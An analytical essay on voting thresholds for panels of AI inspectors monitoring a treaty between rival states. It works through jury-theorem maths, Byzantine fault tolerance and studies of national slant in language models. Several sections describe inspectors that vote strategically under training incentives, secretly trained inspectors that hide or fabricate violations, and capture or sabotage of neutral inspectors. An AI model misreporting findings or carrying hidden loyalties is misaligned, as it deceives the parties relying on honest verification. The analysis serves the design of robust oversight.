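Economists have studied this trade-off in organisations. Sah and Stiglitz's *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986) compares a "polyarchy", where a project goes ahead if any one unit approves it, with a "hierarchy", where every level must approve. Their earlier paper, *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), gives the formulas for two units. If each approves a project with probability *p*, the polyarchy accepts it with probability *p*(2 − *p*) and the hierarchy with probability *p*². Polyarchies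 therefore accept more bad projects and hierarchies reject more good ones, and which performs better depends on the circumstances. In an inspection, reporting a violation corresponds to approving a project.

If the panel tosses a coin whenever its two inspectors disagree, it has the same detection and false alarm rates as one inspector. It catches the 81% of violations that both inspectors flag and half of the 18% on which they split, for a total of 90%. Its false alarm rate is 0.01% plus half of 1.98%, or 1%. Thomopoulos and colleagues proved that, with two similar detectors, any rule that keeps the false alarm rate of a single detector also keeps the detection rate of a single detector.

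They also proved that three or more similar detectors can do better. In the example, majority rule catches 97.2% of violations, compared with 90% for a single inspector, and lowers the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.03%. So A and B would have a reason to add a neutral inspector even if neither suspected the other's model of bias.

Having the inspectors work in turn can also reduce how many cases they read. A committee's members all evaluate every project, whereas the upper levels of a hierarchy evaluate only what the lower levels have passed, and Sah and Stiglitz point out that this can make the costs very different. Suppose the three inspectors work in turn under unanimity and stop as soon as one of them does not flag a case. The second inspector would read only 109 of the 10,000 cases, and the third only 9. The any-flag rule saves almost no reading, because the panel has to keep reading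 each case until somebody flags it, and nobody flags most cases.

### Choosing *k* by the cost of each error

An inspector's vote changes the odds that a violation occurred. In the example, a flag multiplies them by 0.9 ÷ 0.01 = 90, and a vote not to flag multiplies them by 0.1 ÷ 0.99, or about one tenth. With starting odds of 1 to 999, three votes lead to these probabilities:

| Flags | Factor applied to the odds | Probability of a violation |
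|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0.001 | 0.0001% |
| 1 of 3 | 0.92 | 0.09% |
| 2 of 3 | 818 | 45% |
| 3 of 3 | 729,000 | 99.9% |

If one inspector flags a violation and the other two disagree, the probability that A is guilty stays about the same. If two inspectors flag it, the probability rises to 45%, so in a case like this A is still slightly more likely to be innocent than guilty.

The best *k* then depends on how the parties weigh the two errors. If a false accusation is as bad as a missed violation, the panel should report only when a violation is more likely than not, which requires unanimity. If a missed violation is twice as bad, the panel should report at any probability above one third, and majority rule is best. The any-flag rule is best only if a missed violation is about 1,090 times as bad as a false accusation. Some parties might accept a ratio that large for an agreement about catastrophic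 weapons, but probably not for one about paperwork.

Sah and Stiglitz derived the general version of this calculation. They combine the base rate with the gains and losses in one number, β = (1 − α)*z*₂ ÷ α*z*₁, where α is the share of good projects, *z*₁ the gain from accepting a good one and *z*₂ the loss from accepting a bad one. For an inspection, α is the share of cases that are violations. They show that the best *k* exceeds a simple majority when β is greater than one and members are more likely to approve a bad project than to reject a good one. The inspectors in the example meet only the first condition. Violations are rare, which favours a high *k*, but the inspectors are ten times as likely to miss a violation as to raise a false alarm, which favours a low *k*. The parties would need actual error rates to work out which effect is stronger.

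A and B would also need to know how often A cheats, and they are unlikely to agree about that. Thomopoulos and colleagues avoid the problem with the Neyman–Pearson test, a statistical method that fixes an acceptable false alarm rate and then looks for the rule that catches the most violations without exceeding it. A and B would choose majority rule if they accepted one false accusation in 1,000 compliant cases, but they would need unanimity if they accepted only one in 10,000. A false alarm rate is probably easier to negotiate than a cheating rate, because neither government has to say how dishonest it thinks the other is.

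### Larger panels and the jury theorem

Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem concerns voters who choose between two answers by simple majority. If the voters err independently and all have the same probability of being right, and that probability is greater than one half, then an odd-sized group is right more often than any one member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If the probability is less than one half, the group's chance of being right falls towards zero as it grows.

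For inspections, the condition has to hold separately for violations and for compliant cases, so an inspector must flag more than half of the violations and fewer than half of the compliant cases. An inspector that never flagged anything would be right in 99.9% of the 10,000 cases above, but a panel of such inspectors would never catch A.

Rules other than simple majority also become reliable in large groups, as long as the share of votes they require lies between *f* and *d* (1% and 90% in the example). Unanimity always requires 100%, so it catches fewer violations as the panel grows. With nine inspectors, it would catch only 39%. The any-flag rule raises more false alarms as the panel grows, and with nine inspectors it would wrongly report 8.6% of compliant cases. Majority rule with nine inspectors would catch 99.9% of violations and almost never accuse anyone falsely.

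Much of that improvement is possible with far fewer than nine inspectors. Suppose the parties add two inspectors to the original three but still require three flags. The panel catches 99.1% of violations, compared with 72.9% under three-member unanimity, and its false alarm rate is still only 0.001%. This fits Sah and Stiglitz's general result that the best *k* rises more slowly than the size of the committee. They also observe that committees could easily reach perfect decisions if evaluation cost nothing. Another AI inspector may cost little to run, but finding one that errs independently of the others could be much harder.

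### Weighing votes by reliability

All of these rules count votes equally, which wastes information if some inspectors are better than others. In 1986 the engineers Chair and Varshney worked out the best way to combine yes-or-no decisions from independent detectors of different quality. Their rule, as Thomopoulos and colleagues explain, is a weighted vote in which each detector's weight depends on its own detection and false alarm rates. In this section's notation, a flag adds log(*d* ÷ *f*) to the score, and a vote not to flag subtracts log((1 − *f*) ÷ (1 − *d*)). The system reports a violation if the total passes a threshold.

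Suppose one inspector catches 99% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of compliant cases, while two weaker inspectors each catch 60% and wrongly flag 10%. If only the strong inspector flags a case, the odds of a violation rise by a factor of about 196. If only the two weaker ones flag it, the odds fall to about a third of what they were. Majority rule reports no violation in the first case and a violation in the second, the opposite of what the evidence supports.

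*Measurement-based statistical fusion methods for distributed sensor networks* describes Condorcet's equal vote as a simpler version of the same problem, and credits Chow with showing that a weighted majority is the best way to combine independent pattern recognisers. The theory is well established, but rivals would find it hard to use, because a government that accepts a lower weight for its inspector gives up influence over the verdict and admits that its model is worse. Equal votes are easier to agree on, though they may produce more mistakes.

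The weights also depend on the inspectors' error rates, which may be unknown. *Adaptive fusion by reinforcement learning for distributed detection systems* proposes estimating them during operation, by counting how often each detector agrees with the combined decision of all the others. That works if the others are usually right. If two inspectors shared a blind spot, the third would lose weight each time it correctly reported a violation they missed. The Chair–Varshney formula assumes independent decisions, although *Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* extends it to correlated ones.

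Reducing each inspector's findings to a single vote loses information too. Thomopoulos and colleagues describe four sensors that each detect 95% of targets and raise false alarms 5% of the time. A rule that requires two of the four gives 99.95% detection with 1.4% false alarms. A central computer with the sensors' raw measurements could reach 99.98% detection with 0.1% false alarms. They found that sensors can recover most of the difference by sending a few extra bits that indicate confidence. AI inspectors could exchange confidence scores inside the evaluation environment without releasing them, but language models would first have to produce scores that match their actual accuracy.

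### Inspectors that anticipate the rule

So far we have assumed that each inspector flags a case only when its own reading shows a violation. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, argued that rational jurors would not always vote this way, and that juries required to be unanimous could then convict more innocent people than juries under other rules.

They start from the fact that a vote matters only when it changes the result, which under unanimity happens only if all the other jurors vote to convict. A juror who privately thinks the defendant is innocent can therefore reason that if their vote matters, everyone else has seen evidence of guilt and is probably right. That juror then votes to convict. But if every juror ignored their own evidence in this way, the other votes would carry no information, and each juror would have reason to rely on their own evidence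 again. In the model's equilibrium, jurors who saw evidence of innocence vote to convict some of the time.

Suppose each juror's private evidence is right 70% of the time, and guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand. In a jury of three under unanimity, jurors with evidence of innocence vote to convict 31% of the time. In a jury of six they do so 65% of the time, because five other votes for guilt are more persuasive than two. The consequences are as follows:

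| Jury and rule | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants convicted |
|---|---|---|
| Three jurors, unanimity, honest votes | 2.7% | 34% |
| Three jurors, unanimity, strategic votes | 14% | 50% |
| Three jurors, two votes needed | 22% | 78% |
| Six jurors, unanimity, honest votes | 0.07% | 12% |
| Six jurors, unanimity, strategic votes | 19% | 52% |
| Six jurors, four votes needed | 7% | 74% |

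If jurors vote strategically, unanimity protects the innocent better than majority rule with three jurors, but much worse with six. Feddersen and Pesendorfer also found that as the jury grows, the chance of a mistake approaches zero under any fixed share of votes short of unanimity, but not under unanimity itself.

Asking jurors to vote one after another doesn't remove the problem. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* notes that Dekel and Piccione (2000) derived the same predictions for sequential votes. For example, if the three inspectors work in turn and the panel stops at the first one that doesn't flag, the third receives a case only when the other two have flagged it, so it knows how they voted.

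### The laboratory test

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the theory on people. They gave groups a jury-like decision where each member had private information that pointed to one of two answers. They varied the group size (three or six members), the votes needed for a "conviction" (a majority or all), and whether members could deliberate before voting.

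Under unanimity, a large fraction of the subjects voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own information pointed to innocence. This is roughly what Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted, and it is good evidence that people take the rule into account. But wrongful group convictions were rarer under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of what their theory predicted.

Under unanimity, small differences between how individuals vote and what the theory predicts can greatly change the group's verdicts. In the six-juror example above, the theory predicts that jurors with evidence of innocence vote to convict 65% of the time, which results in convictions for 19% of innocent defendants. If they vote to convict 50% of the time instead, the figure drops to 7.5%, about the same as when four votes out of six are enough to convict. So unanimity can still protect the innocent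 if jurors are only somewhat less strategic than the model assumes.

Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* objects that the simple model leaves out mistrials and conversation between jurors. When a real trial requires unanimity, one holdout usually causes a mistrial, and the defendant may face another jury. So a juror with doubts can vote honestly without setting a guilty person free. Cankaya's release rule has the same structure, since a split between the clusters opens an investigation and clears nobody. An inspector that expects a competent investigation has little reason to suppress its dissent. But with the error rates used here, about 300 of the 10,000 cases would go to investigation, nearly all of them innocent.

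### When a trained model would vote strategically

A language model that reports what it finds in the logs votes honestly, whatever *k* is. Training may change this, depending on what it rewards. If developers score the model on whether its own flag was correct, training gives it no incentive to take the other inspectors into account. If they score it on whether the panel's verdict was correct, it learns only from cases in which its vote changed the verdict. That can teach it to vote strategically even if it never reasons explicitly about the rule.

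Under unanimity, the other two inspectors both flag in only about 9 of the 10,000 cases, and 8 of those 9 are violations. A model trained on panel verdicts would learn almost entirely from these few cases. Given the 45% figure above, it should flag even when its own reading shows nothing if a missed violation is more than about 1.2 times as bad as a false accusation. Majority rule also becomes better than unanimity at this ratio. More generally, under the assumptions used here, honest inspectors gain nothing by voting strategically if the parties have chosen the best *k* for the base rate and for how they weigh the two errors.

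Training data could make the problem much worse. Real violations would be rare, so developers would probably add artificial ones, perhaps until half of the training cases were violations. When two inspectors flagged a case and the third did not, there would then be a violation more than 99% of the time. If the developers trained all three inspectors on such data, scored them on the panel's verdict under unanimity and treated both errors as equally bad, each inspector would flag about 29% of the cases in which it had found nothing, according to the same model of strategic voting. The panel would then wrongly report 2.6% of compliant cases, or about 257 of the 10,000 realistic cases, compared with 3 for honest inspectors under majority rule.

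Training could also lead two inspectors to flag everything, leaving the third to decide alone, so the three together would work no better than a single inspector.

These outcomes occur only if all three suppliers train this way. If only one did, its inspector would flag every case, so an accusation would depend on the other two both flagging it. They would catch 81% of violations and make about one false accusation in 10,000 cases. Rivals that train their models separately may therefore avoid the worst version without trying to. The habit would also be easy to detect by testing inspectors on cases known to be compliant, because an inspector of the 29% kind would flag about 30% of them instead of 1%.

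## What one hostile inspector can block or fabricate under each rule

Honest inspectors sometimes miss violations and sometimes raise false alarms, and a well-chosen rule can correct many of these mistakes. A hostile inspector always votes the way its supplier wants, so more evidence does not change its vote. Under unanimity, three honest inspectors have a 98% chance of catching a secret training run that left three records, but that chance falls to zero if country A's inspector never flags anything.

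### The threshold conditions

Let *h* be the number of hostile inspectors on a panel of *n*. To isolate the effect of the hostile inspectors' votes, suppose for now that honest inspectors flag every true violation and nothing else.

If the hostile inspectors want a false accusation, they can raise *h* flags, and the honest inspectors add none. The system reports a violation once it has *k* flags, so a false accusation is impossible only if

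*k* ≥ *h* + 1.

If the hostile inspectors want a veto, they withhold their flags, and only the *n* − *h* honest inspectors flag the violation. A veto is therefore impossible only if

*k* ≤ *n* − *h*.

A value of *k* can meet both conditions only if *h* + 1 ≤ *n* − *h*, or *n* ≥ 2*h* + 1, so honest inspectors must outnumber hostile ones. If they outnumber them by exactly one, majority rule is the only rule that works.

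The table applies these conditions to panels of two, three and five inspectors. Its last two columns assume that honest inspectors make independent errors at the rates used earlier (90% detection and 1% false alarms), instead of assuming that they are perfect.

| Panel and rule | Hostile votes needed for a veto | Hostile votes needed for a false accusation | Violations caught if one inspector never flags | Compliant cases reported if one inspector always flags |
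|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, any-flag (*k* = 1) | 2 | 1 | 90% | 100% |
| Two, majority or unanimity (*k* = 2) | 1 | 2 | 0% | 1% |
| Three, any-flag (*k* = 1) | 3 | 1 | 99% | 100% |
| Three, majority (*k* = 2) | 2 | 2 | 81% | 1.99% |
| Three, unanimity (*k* = 3) | 1 | 3 | 0% | 0.01% |
| Five, any-flag (*k* = 1) | 5 | 1 | 99.99% | 100% |
| Five, majority (*k* = 3) | 3 | 3 | 94.8% | 0.06% |
| Five, unanimity (*k* = 5) | 1 | 5 | 0% | 0.000001% |

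The two hostile-vote counts in each row add up to *n* + 1, so when *k* rises by one, a false accusation needs one more hostile vote and a veto needs one fewer.

Under majority rule with three inspectors, a single hostile inspector can't decide every case, but it can still lower detection or raise false alarms. If A's inspector never flags, the other two must both flag, and detection falls from 97.2% to 0.9², or 81%. If B's inspector always flags, a mistaken flag from either of the others causes a false alarm, and the false alarm rate rises from 0.03% to 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. In a round of 3,200 checks on an honest A, that would mean about 64 false accusations instead of one.

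Two hostile inspectors on the same side of a five-member panel do more harm, even though the panel still meets the condition *n* ≥ 2*h* + 1. If neither ever flags, majority rule catches a violation only when all three honest inspectors flag it, which happens 72.9% of the time. If both always flag, the panel wrongly reports a violation in 2.97% of compliant cases.

### Why no rule works for two parties alone

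With two inspectors, one of them hostile, preventing a false accusation requires *k* = 2 and preventing a veto requires *k* = 1, so no threshold prevents both. Weighted votes or a tie-breaking procedure would not help. In the earlier example of the March training run, B's inspector flags and A's stays silent both when A's is hiding a violation and when B's is inventing one. Without randomization, a rule that uses only the votes must give the same verdict in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. If the rule instead reports a violation with probability *r*, it misses the real violation with probability 1 − *r* and makes the false accusation with probability *r*, so the two error probabilities always add up to one.

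The argument extends to any panel in which honest inspectors don't outnumber hostile ones. Such a panel can be split into two groups of at most *h* members. If one group flags and the other stays silent, either could be the hostile one, and the votes would look the same in both cases. So every voting rule needs *n* ≥ 2*h* + 1, including rules that don't simply count flags.

A and B can avoid a wrong verdict if they accept that some inspections will produce no verdict. Under Cankaya's release rule, two inspectors that disagree release nothing, so one hostile inspector cannot cause a false accusation or a false clearance, but it can block every result its supplier dislikes. Suppose a panel of *n* inspectors, *h* of them hostile, needs *q* matching votes for either verdict and otherwise opens an investigation. The hostile inspectors cannot produce a wrong verdict if *q* ≥ *h* + 1, and they cannot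 block a correct one if *q* ≤ *n* − *h*. These are the same two limits, so the third outcome lets the two parties choose between kinds of failure but does not prevent failure.

### The neutral inspector decides every contested case

The threshold conditions allow hostile inspectors to vote either way. The problem is much easier in an inspection of A because everyone can predict which way each side's hostile inspectors will vote, since B's side gains from flags and A's side gains from silence.

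Suppose that *a* inspectors are loyal to A, *b* are loyal to B and *c* are neutral. If A is innocent, B's inspectors raise *b* flags, so preventing a false accusation requires *k* ≥ *b* + 1. If A is guilty, B's inspectors still flag, this time correctly, and the neutral inspectors join them. Preventing a veto therefore requires *k* ≤ *b* + *c*. Together,

*b* + 1 ≤ *k* ≤ *b* + *c*.

A suitable *k* exists whenever *c* is at least one. A panel with three inspectors from each side and one neutral inspector works with *k* = 4, even though six of its seven members are hostile. The number of A's inspectors does not appear in the formula because they never flag.

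The smallest workable panel has one inspector from each rival, one neutral inspector and *k* = 2. On paper the three have equal power, since each can change the result in two of the four possible combinations of the other two votes. But when both rivals' inspectors are hostile, their votes always split, and the neutral inspector decides every case. The panel then has exactly the neutral inspector's error rates:

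| Inspectors supplied by A and B | Violations caught | Compliant cases wrongly reported |
|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 97.2% | 0.03% |
| A's hostile, B's honest | 81% | 0.01% |
| A's honest, B's hostile | 99% | 1.99% |
| Both hostile | 90% | 1% |
| None, neutral inspector alone | 90% | 1% |

Adding the rivals' inspectors reduces both kinds of error only if both inspectors are honest. If one is hostile, the panel makes fewer errors of one kind and more of the other than the neutral inspector would alone. A and B might still want their own inspectors on the panel for political reasons, but they should choose the neutral one as carefully as if it were the only inspector.

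Adding neutral inspectors restores the lost accuracy. With one inspector from each rival and three neutral ones, *k* = 3 requires flags from two neutral inspectors, because B's inspector always supplies the third. The panel again catches 97.2% of violations and wrongly reports 0.03% of compliant cases, even when both rivals' inspectors are hostile.

All this assumes that B wants A's violations reported. B might overlook a breach in return for a trade concession, and its inspector would then not report it. To protect other states against such a bargain, the neutral inspectors must be able to reach *k* by themselves, which requires *k* ≤ *c*.

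### Excluding the inspected party's inspector

Removing A's inspector from a joint panel stops A from voting on its own case, but achieves little under majority rule. A hostile inspector from A never flags, so removing it leaves the number of flags unchanged. A majority still requires two flags, so B's inspector and the neutral one must both flag.

If A's inspector is honest, removing it makes the panel less likely to catch A. Detection falls from 97.2% to 81% when B's inspector is also honest, and from 99% to 90% when B's is hostile. False alarms fall too. Both fall because, for a fixed *k*, A's inspector can only add flags, so removing it can only reduce the number of reports against A.

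Under unanimity, excluding A's inspector from a panel of three removes A's veto over every finding. This lowers *k* from 3 to 2, so the neutral inspector decides whenever B's inspector flags.

A would still need its own machine in the evaluation environment, because in Cankaya's design A's cluster checks that B's cluster sends out only the agreed result. A could give up its vote and keep this protection for its secrets.

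In an agreement among many states, inspectors from members with no stake in a dispute could serve as the neutral ones, so no outside body would have to supply a model. If five states each supply one inspector and B accuses A, the other three are neutral and any *k* from 2 to 4 works.

### Blocs of allied suppliers

Some of those three states may be allies of A or B, and companies can also belong to a bloc. Cankaya treats a government and its domestic companies as one side, so inspectors from three American laboratories would give that side three votes.

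The table shows how alliances change the workable values of *k* in the five-state example.

| Alliances | Loyal to A | Loyal to B | Neutral | Workable *k* when A is inspected | Workable *k* when B is inspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2, 3 or 4 | 2, 3 or 4 |
| One ally each | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Two allies for B | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| One ally for A, two for B | 2 | 3 | 0 | None | None |

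In the third row, majority rule (*k* = 3) would let B's bloc convict A on its own and veto every finding against B. The parties could instead set *k* at 4 for inspections of A and 2 for inspections of B. These thresholds would give both sides the same protection, even though they look unfair.

If the parties insist on one *k* for everyone, it has to exceed the size of the larger bloc and be no greater than the size of the smaller bloc plus the number of neutral inspectors. That requires

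*c* ≥ |*a* − *b*| + 1.

So if A has one inspector and B's bloc has three, the panel needs three neutral members instead of one. Giving each bloc a single vote would be simpler, but the parties would have to agree on who is allied with whom and revise that agreement when alliances changed, perhaps just before an inspection that one of them feared.

### Bribing or capturing the neutral inspector

On a panel with a single neutral inspector, A can hide a violation if that inspector fails to report it, and B can fabricate one if the inspector falsely flags it. Both parties therefore have a strong reason to bribe or threaten the inspector's supplier, or to tamper with the supplier's model.

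Suppose that the rivals may have captured *t* of the *c* neutral inspectors, and nobody knows which ones or for which side. The captured inspectors could add *t* flags against an innocent A or withhold *t* flags from a guilty one, so the conditions become

*b* + *t* + 1 ≤ *k* ≤ *b* + *c* − *t*.

This requires *c* ≥ 2*t* + 1, the original condition applied to the neutral inspectors alone. A panel with only one neutral inspector cannot withstand any capture, and it needs three to withstand the capture of one. Capture would still reduce accuracy. With one inspector from each rival, three neutral inspectors and *k* = 3, the panel would catch 81% of violations if A had captured one neutral inspector, and would wrongly report violations in 1.99% of compliant cases if B had.

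An inspector could also be captured through its hardware. To fake a clean result under Cankaya's design, A would have to defeat B's and the third party's equipment at the same time and make both produce plausible outputs. A could rehearse the attack in secret on copies of the equipment. Cankaya doubts that rivals will trust commercial suppliers to resist foreign governments, or even their own. The main defence is that the clusters use different hardware and software, which should stop one attack from working on all of them. For human inspection teams, the paper suggests mixing people of different backgrounds who watch one another.

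Majority rule makes the neutral inspector a more valuable target than Cankaya's release rule does. If A captures that inspector under majority rule, A gets a clean verdict even when B's inspector flags a violation. Under the release rule, B's dissent would still open an investigation, but this also lets B open one whenever it likes.

A may not need to capture the neutral inspector if it can switch the inspector off. The evaluation environment is in A's building, and Cankaya lists a secure power supply as an open question. If a missing vote counts as silence, A could gain a veto by cutting power to the neutral cluster. If it counts as a flag, B has a reason to sabotage the same cluster. It is safer to repeat the inspection whenever a vote is missing, although A could then cause delay through repeated failures.

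### Why some systems need 3*h* + 1 participants

Computer scientists call a participant *Byzantine* if it may behave in any way, including by lying. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which generals camped around an enemy city must agree on a plan. They can communicate only by messenger, and some may be traitors. Lamport and colleagues proved that with ordinary messages the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if they make up more than two thirds of the total. Coping with *h* traitors therefore takes at least 3*h* + 1 generals, compared with 2*h* + 1 inspectors for a vote.

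The numbers differ because a vote assumes that everyone counts the same ballots, whereas a traitor can tell one general to attack and another to retreat. The same problem could arise in an evaluation environment where each party's cluster does its own count. Suppose A's cluster sends "no flag" to B's cluster and "flag" to the neutral cluster. If the neutral cluster then reports to B's cluster that it received "flag", B's cluster cannot determine whether A's cluster sent two different votes or the neutral cluster misreported the one it received.

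A fourth cluster solves the problem. Each of the other three tells the other two what it received from A's cluster, then takes the majority of its three values. If A's cluster is hostile, all three see the same values and settle on the same vote. If one of the three is hostile and misreports A's vote, the two correct reports outweigh the false one. Lamport and colleagues also showed that approximate agreement, such as attacking within ten minutes of each other, needs just as many generals. Inspectors that exchanged confidence scores instead of votes would probably still need the fourth cluster.

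Digital signatures remove the need for the fourth participant. If A's cluster signs two contradictory votes, the others can compare them and prove that it cheated. Cankaya's optical splitters also make it difficult to send contradictory votes, because every cluster receives light from the same signal. But Lamport and colleagues warned that even over a shared wire, a faulty device can send a borderline signal that some receivers read as 0 and others as 1. Signed votes would solve that problem. The stored hashes already give A's evidence similar protection. Neither signatures nor hashes make a vote truthful, so the panel still needs enough honest inspectors to reach the right verdict.

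Delays are another reason for the larger number. If messages can be arbitrarily late, a system cannot wait for every participant, because *h* of them may never answer. It must act on *n* − *h* answers, of which *h* may be false. The honest answers outnumber the false ones only if *n* − 2*h* > *h*, which again gives *n* ≥ 3*h* + 1.

*Separating Agreement from Execution for Byzantine Fault Tolerant Services* (Yin, Martin and colleagues, 2003) showed that a network needs this many computers only to agree on the order of its tasks. Once the order is fixed, 2*g* + 1 servers can do the work even if *g* of them are faulty, and *g* + 1 matching replies prove that an answer is correct. A joint inspection could likewise use four small computers to settle which case comes next and three much more expensive AI inspectors to judge it. With an added filter that blocked minority answers to protect confidential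 data, the paper's prototype ran 16% slower than an earlier fault-tolerant system on a file-server test.

They also point out that extra servers can weaken confidentiality, because an attacker can steal the secrets by breaking into only the weakest one. Inspections have the same problem, since every neutral inspector the parties add to guard against capture is another program that reads A's secrets.

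Matching replies are proof only when all honest servers return the same answer. Cachin, Schubert and Vukolić (2016) note in *Non-determinism in Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Replication* that the standard way of copying a service across several machines requires a deterministic application, one that always produces the same output from the same input. Hash calculations meet this requirement, but two honest models can disagree about a research project's purpose, and a hostile third model then breaks the tie.

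Lamport and colleagues did not see such ties as a problem. They argued that a few traitors can change a majority vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, "in which case neither decision could be called bad". That may be reasonable for generals choosing a plan, but the inspectors are deciding whether A exceeded the cap, and one of the two verdicts is wrong even when honest inspectors find the case difficult.

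### How many hostile inspectors would blind a large panel

Marano, Matta and Tong (2009), in *Distributed Detection in the Presence of Byzantine Attacks*, studied a similar problem in sensor networks, where a central computer combines reports from many sensors to decide whether a target is present. They worked out the smallest share of corrupted sensors that makes reliable detection impossible, however many sensors the network has. Beyond that share, the computer's decisions are no better than a coin toss.

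The calculation is short for yes-or-no votes. Suppose a share *s* of a large panel is hostile, knows the truth and always votes against it. On a true violation, only honest inspectors flag, so the proportion of flags is (1 − *s*)*d*, where *d* is their detection rate. On a compliant case, the hostile inspectors all flag and some honest ones do so by mistake, which gives (1 − *s*)*f* + *s*, where *f* is the false alarm rate. The panel is blind when the two proportions are equal:

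*s* = (*d* − *f*) ÷ (1 + *d* − *f*).

The critical share is 47% for inspectors that catch 90% of violations and wrongly flag 1% of compliant cases. It falls to 33% for inspectors that catch 60% of violations and wrongly flag 10% of compliant cases.

Marano, Matta and Tong assumed that the corrupted sensors know the truth. If hostile inspectors must rely on their own readings and reverse them, the critical share rises to one half, whatever *d* and *f* are. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) likewise states that a fusion centre can decide reliably as the network grows unless more than half of its sensors are corrupted. *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (2013) derives a formula for the critical share and considers smaller networks, where it matters whether the attackers know the fusion rule.

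Inspectors that always vote the same way are less dangerous than these attackers. If 80% of a large panel never flagged anything, 18% of the panel would still flag a typical violation, and only 0.2% would flag a compliant case. A low enough *k* would separate the two, but the parties would have to know roughly how many inspectors were built never to flag a violation. That would be hard to estimate, because an honest inspector may also vote "no violation" in nearly every case.

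The usual method of finding corrupted sensors would struggle to distinguish an inspector that never flags from an honest one. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* describes this method, in which the fusion centre counts how often each sensor's report differs from the combined decision. Suppose that A's inspector never flags, B's always does and a neutral one decides, in 10,000 cases that include 10 violations. B's inspector would disagree with the verdict about 9,890 times and stand out. A's would disagree about 109 times, compared with about 100 for an honest inspector in its place.

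## Whether a party can build allegiance into its inspector, and whether anyone would notice

Country B cannot easily tell from the votes whether A's inspector is hostile, so it would have to examine the model itself. The model might lean towards A because of the text it learned from or the laws its developer obeys, even if nobody intended this. A might have secretly trained it to judge fairly in most cases and protect A in a few. Or A might have taught it a reading of the agreement that suits A and that A is ready to defend in public. All three could produce the same votes, but B would need different evidence to show each one, and only the secret training clearly involves bad faith.

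### How models from different countries differ

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically prominent people in the six official languages of the United Nations, and measured how positively each description portrayed its subject. Models from different regions portrayed different people favourably. US models answering in English were much more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese, which were mostly more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

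That comparison changes the language as well as the developer's country, so it can't separate their effects. Critics of such tests also point out that a model's stated opinion can change with the wording of the question, and that some models agree with almost anything. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, designed a test to deal with both problems. They put statements on seven US–China topics to 11 models in English and Mandarin, and collected 19,712 answers. Each statement came in two opposite forms. For example, one said that a US commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it, and the other said the reverse. A model that agreed with both scored zero.

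On a scale from −2 (most favourable to China) to +2 (most favourable to the US), the five Chinese models averaged −0.75, all below zero. The five US models averaged +0.12 and fell on both sides of zero. Asking in Mandarin moved all 11 models towards China, by 0.84 on average, which is nearly as large as the 0.87 gap between the two groups. Portuguese moved them by only 0.12, so most of the shift was specific to Mandarin, and the objection about language is a serious one. Once the scoring balanced the two opposite forms, it made almost no difference which one a model received, so the objection about wording has little force against this study.

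If A is China and its laboratory notes are in Chinese, the language could influence every inspector, including B's. The gap between US and Chinese models also varies by subject. It was 1.50 points on Taiwan and 0.84 on technology and semiconductors, but only 0.14 on the dominance of the dollar.

Local rules may add to the slant. Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 political questions to Chinese and non-Chinese models in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. The Chinese models refused more often and gave shorter and less accurate answers, and the model's origin mattered more than the language of the question. The differences were smaller on less sensitive questions, which suggests that technology and markets do not fully explain them, but Pan and Xu caution that their study cannot show that regulation caused the refusals. In an inspection, a refusal to discuss a sensitive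 laboratory would have the same effect as a vote not to flag, unless the parties had agreed to treat missing votes differently.

### Where the slant comes from

In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared seven small open models before and after post-training, the stage in which a developer teaches a model how to respond to users. They gave the models short scenarios, such as a country shooting down a foreign military aircraft that had entered its airspace, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. They also asked which had acted less justifiably, and kept only the scenarios in which the two answers were usually consistent.

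After post-training, six of the seven models had moved towards their developer's side. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 moved the most, from roughly even odds to about 18 to 1 in China's favour when asked in English. The other three Chinese models ended close to neutral or leaned against China. Seven models are too few to establish a general pattern, since random shifts would produce a split at least this uneven one time in eight. The models may also have had preferences before post-training that the test did not bring out.

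Even so, the Qwen result shows that post-training can create a strong national preference, and post-training is the stage a supplier controls most directly. An outsider who measured the preference could not tell whether Alibaba had intended it.

Other studies found slants that don't follow the developer's country. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) gave 12 US and 12 Chinese models requests for help with gaining power or taking it from someone else, and varied the nationalities of the user and the person affected. Both groups of models were more willing to help others take power from Americans than to help Americans take power from others. Martorell and colleagues expected the bias to follow the developer's country but detected no such pattern. The overall differences were small. Refusal rates for the US and its allies differed from those for China and its allies by at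 most 1.7 percentage points. Refusing to help someone is different from judging what they did, so this is only indirect evidence about inspectors.

*Geopolitical alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) measured judgements more directly by asking four models to score two policies from 0 to 100, changing only the country said to support them. GPT-5 gave the policies an average of 80.5 with US support and 66.6 with Chinese support. The Chinese model DeepSeek barely distinguished between the two, at 85.2 and 84.8. But when Chupilkin asked DeepSeek to justify its scores, its averages fell to 74.8 with US support and 61.5 with Chinese support, a gap almost as large as GPT-5's.

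The experiment used only ten runs for each combination of policy and country, so the exact scores are uncertain. But it suggests that asking an inspector to explain its vote could change the vote, so the parties would need to test inspectors under the same instructions they will use in real inspections.

### Whether slant would change a finding of violation

Nobody appears to have tested this directly. A direct test would give models from rival countries the same raw logs, some with violations and some without, and measure whether each model misses its own side's violations more often. The studies above measured opinions, sympathies or willingness to help.

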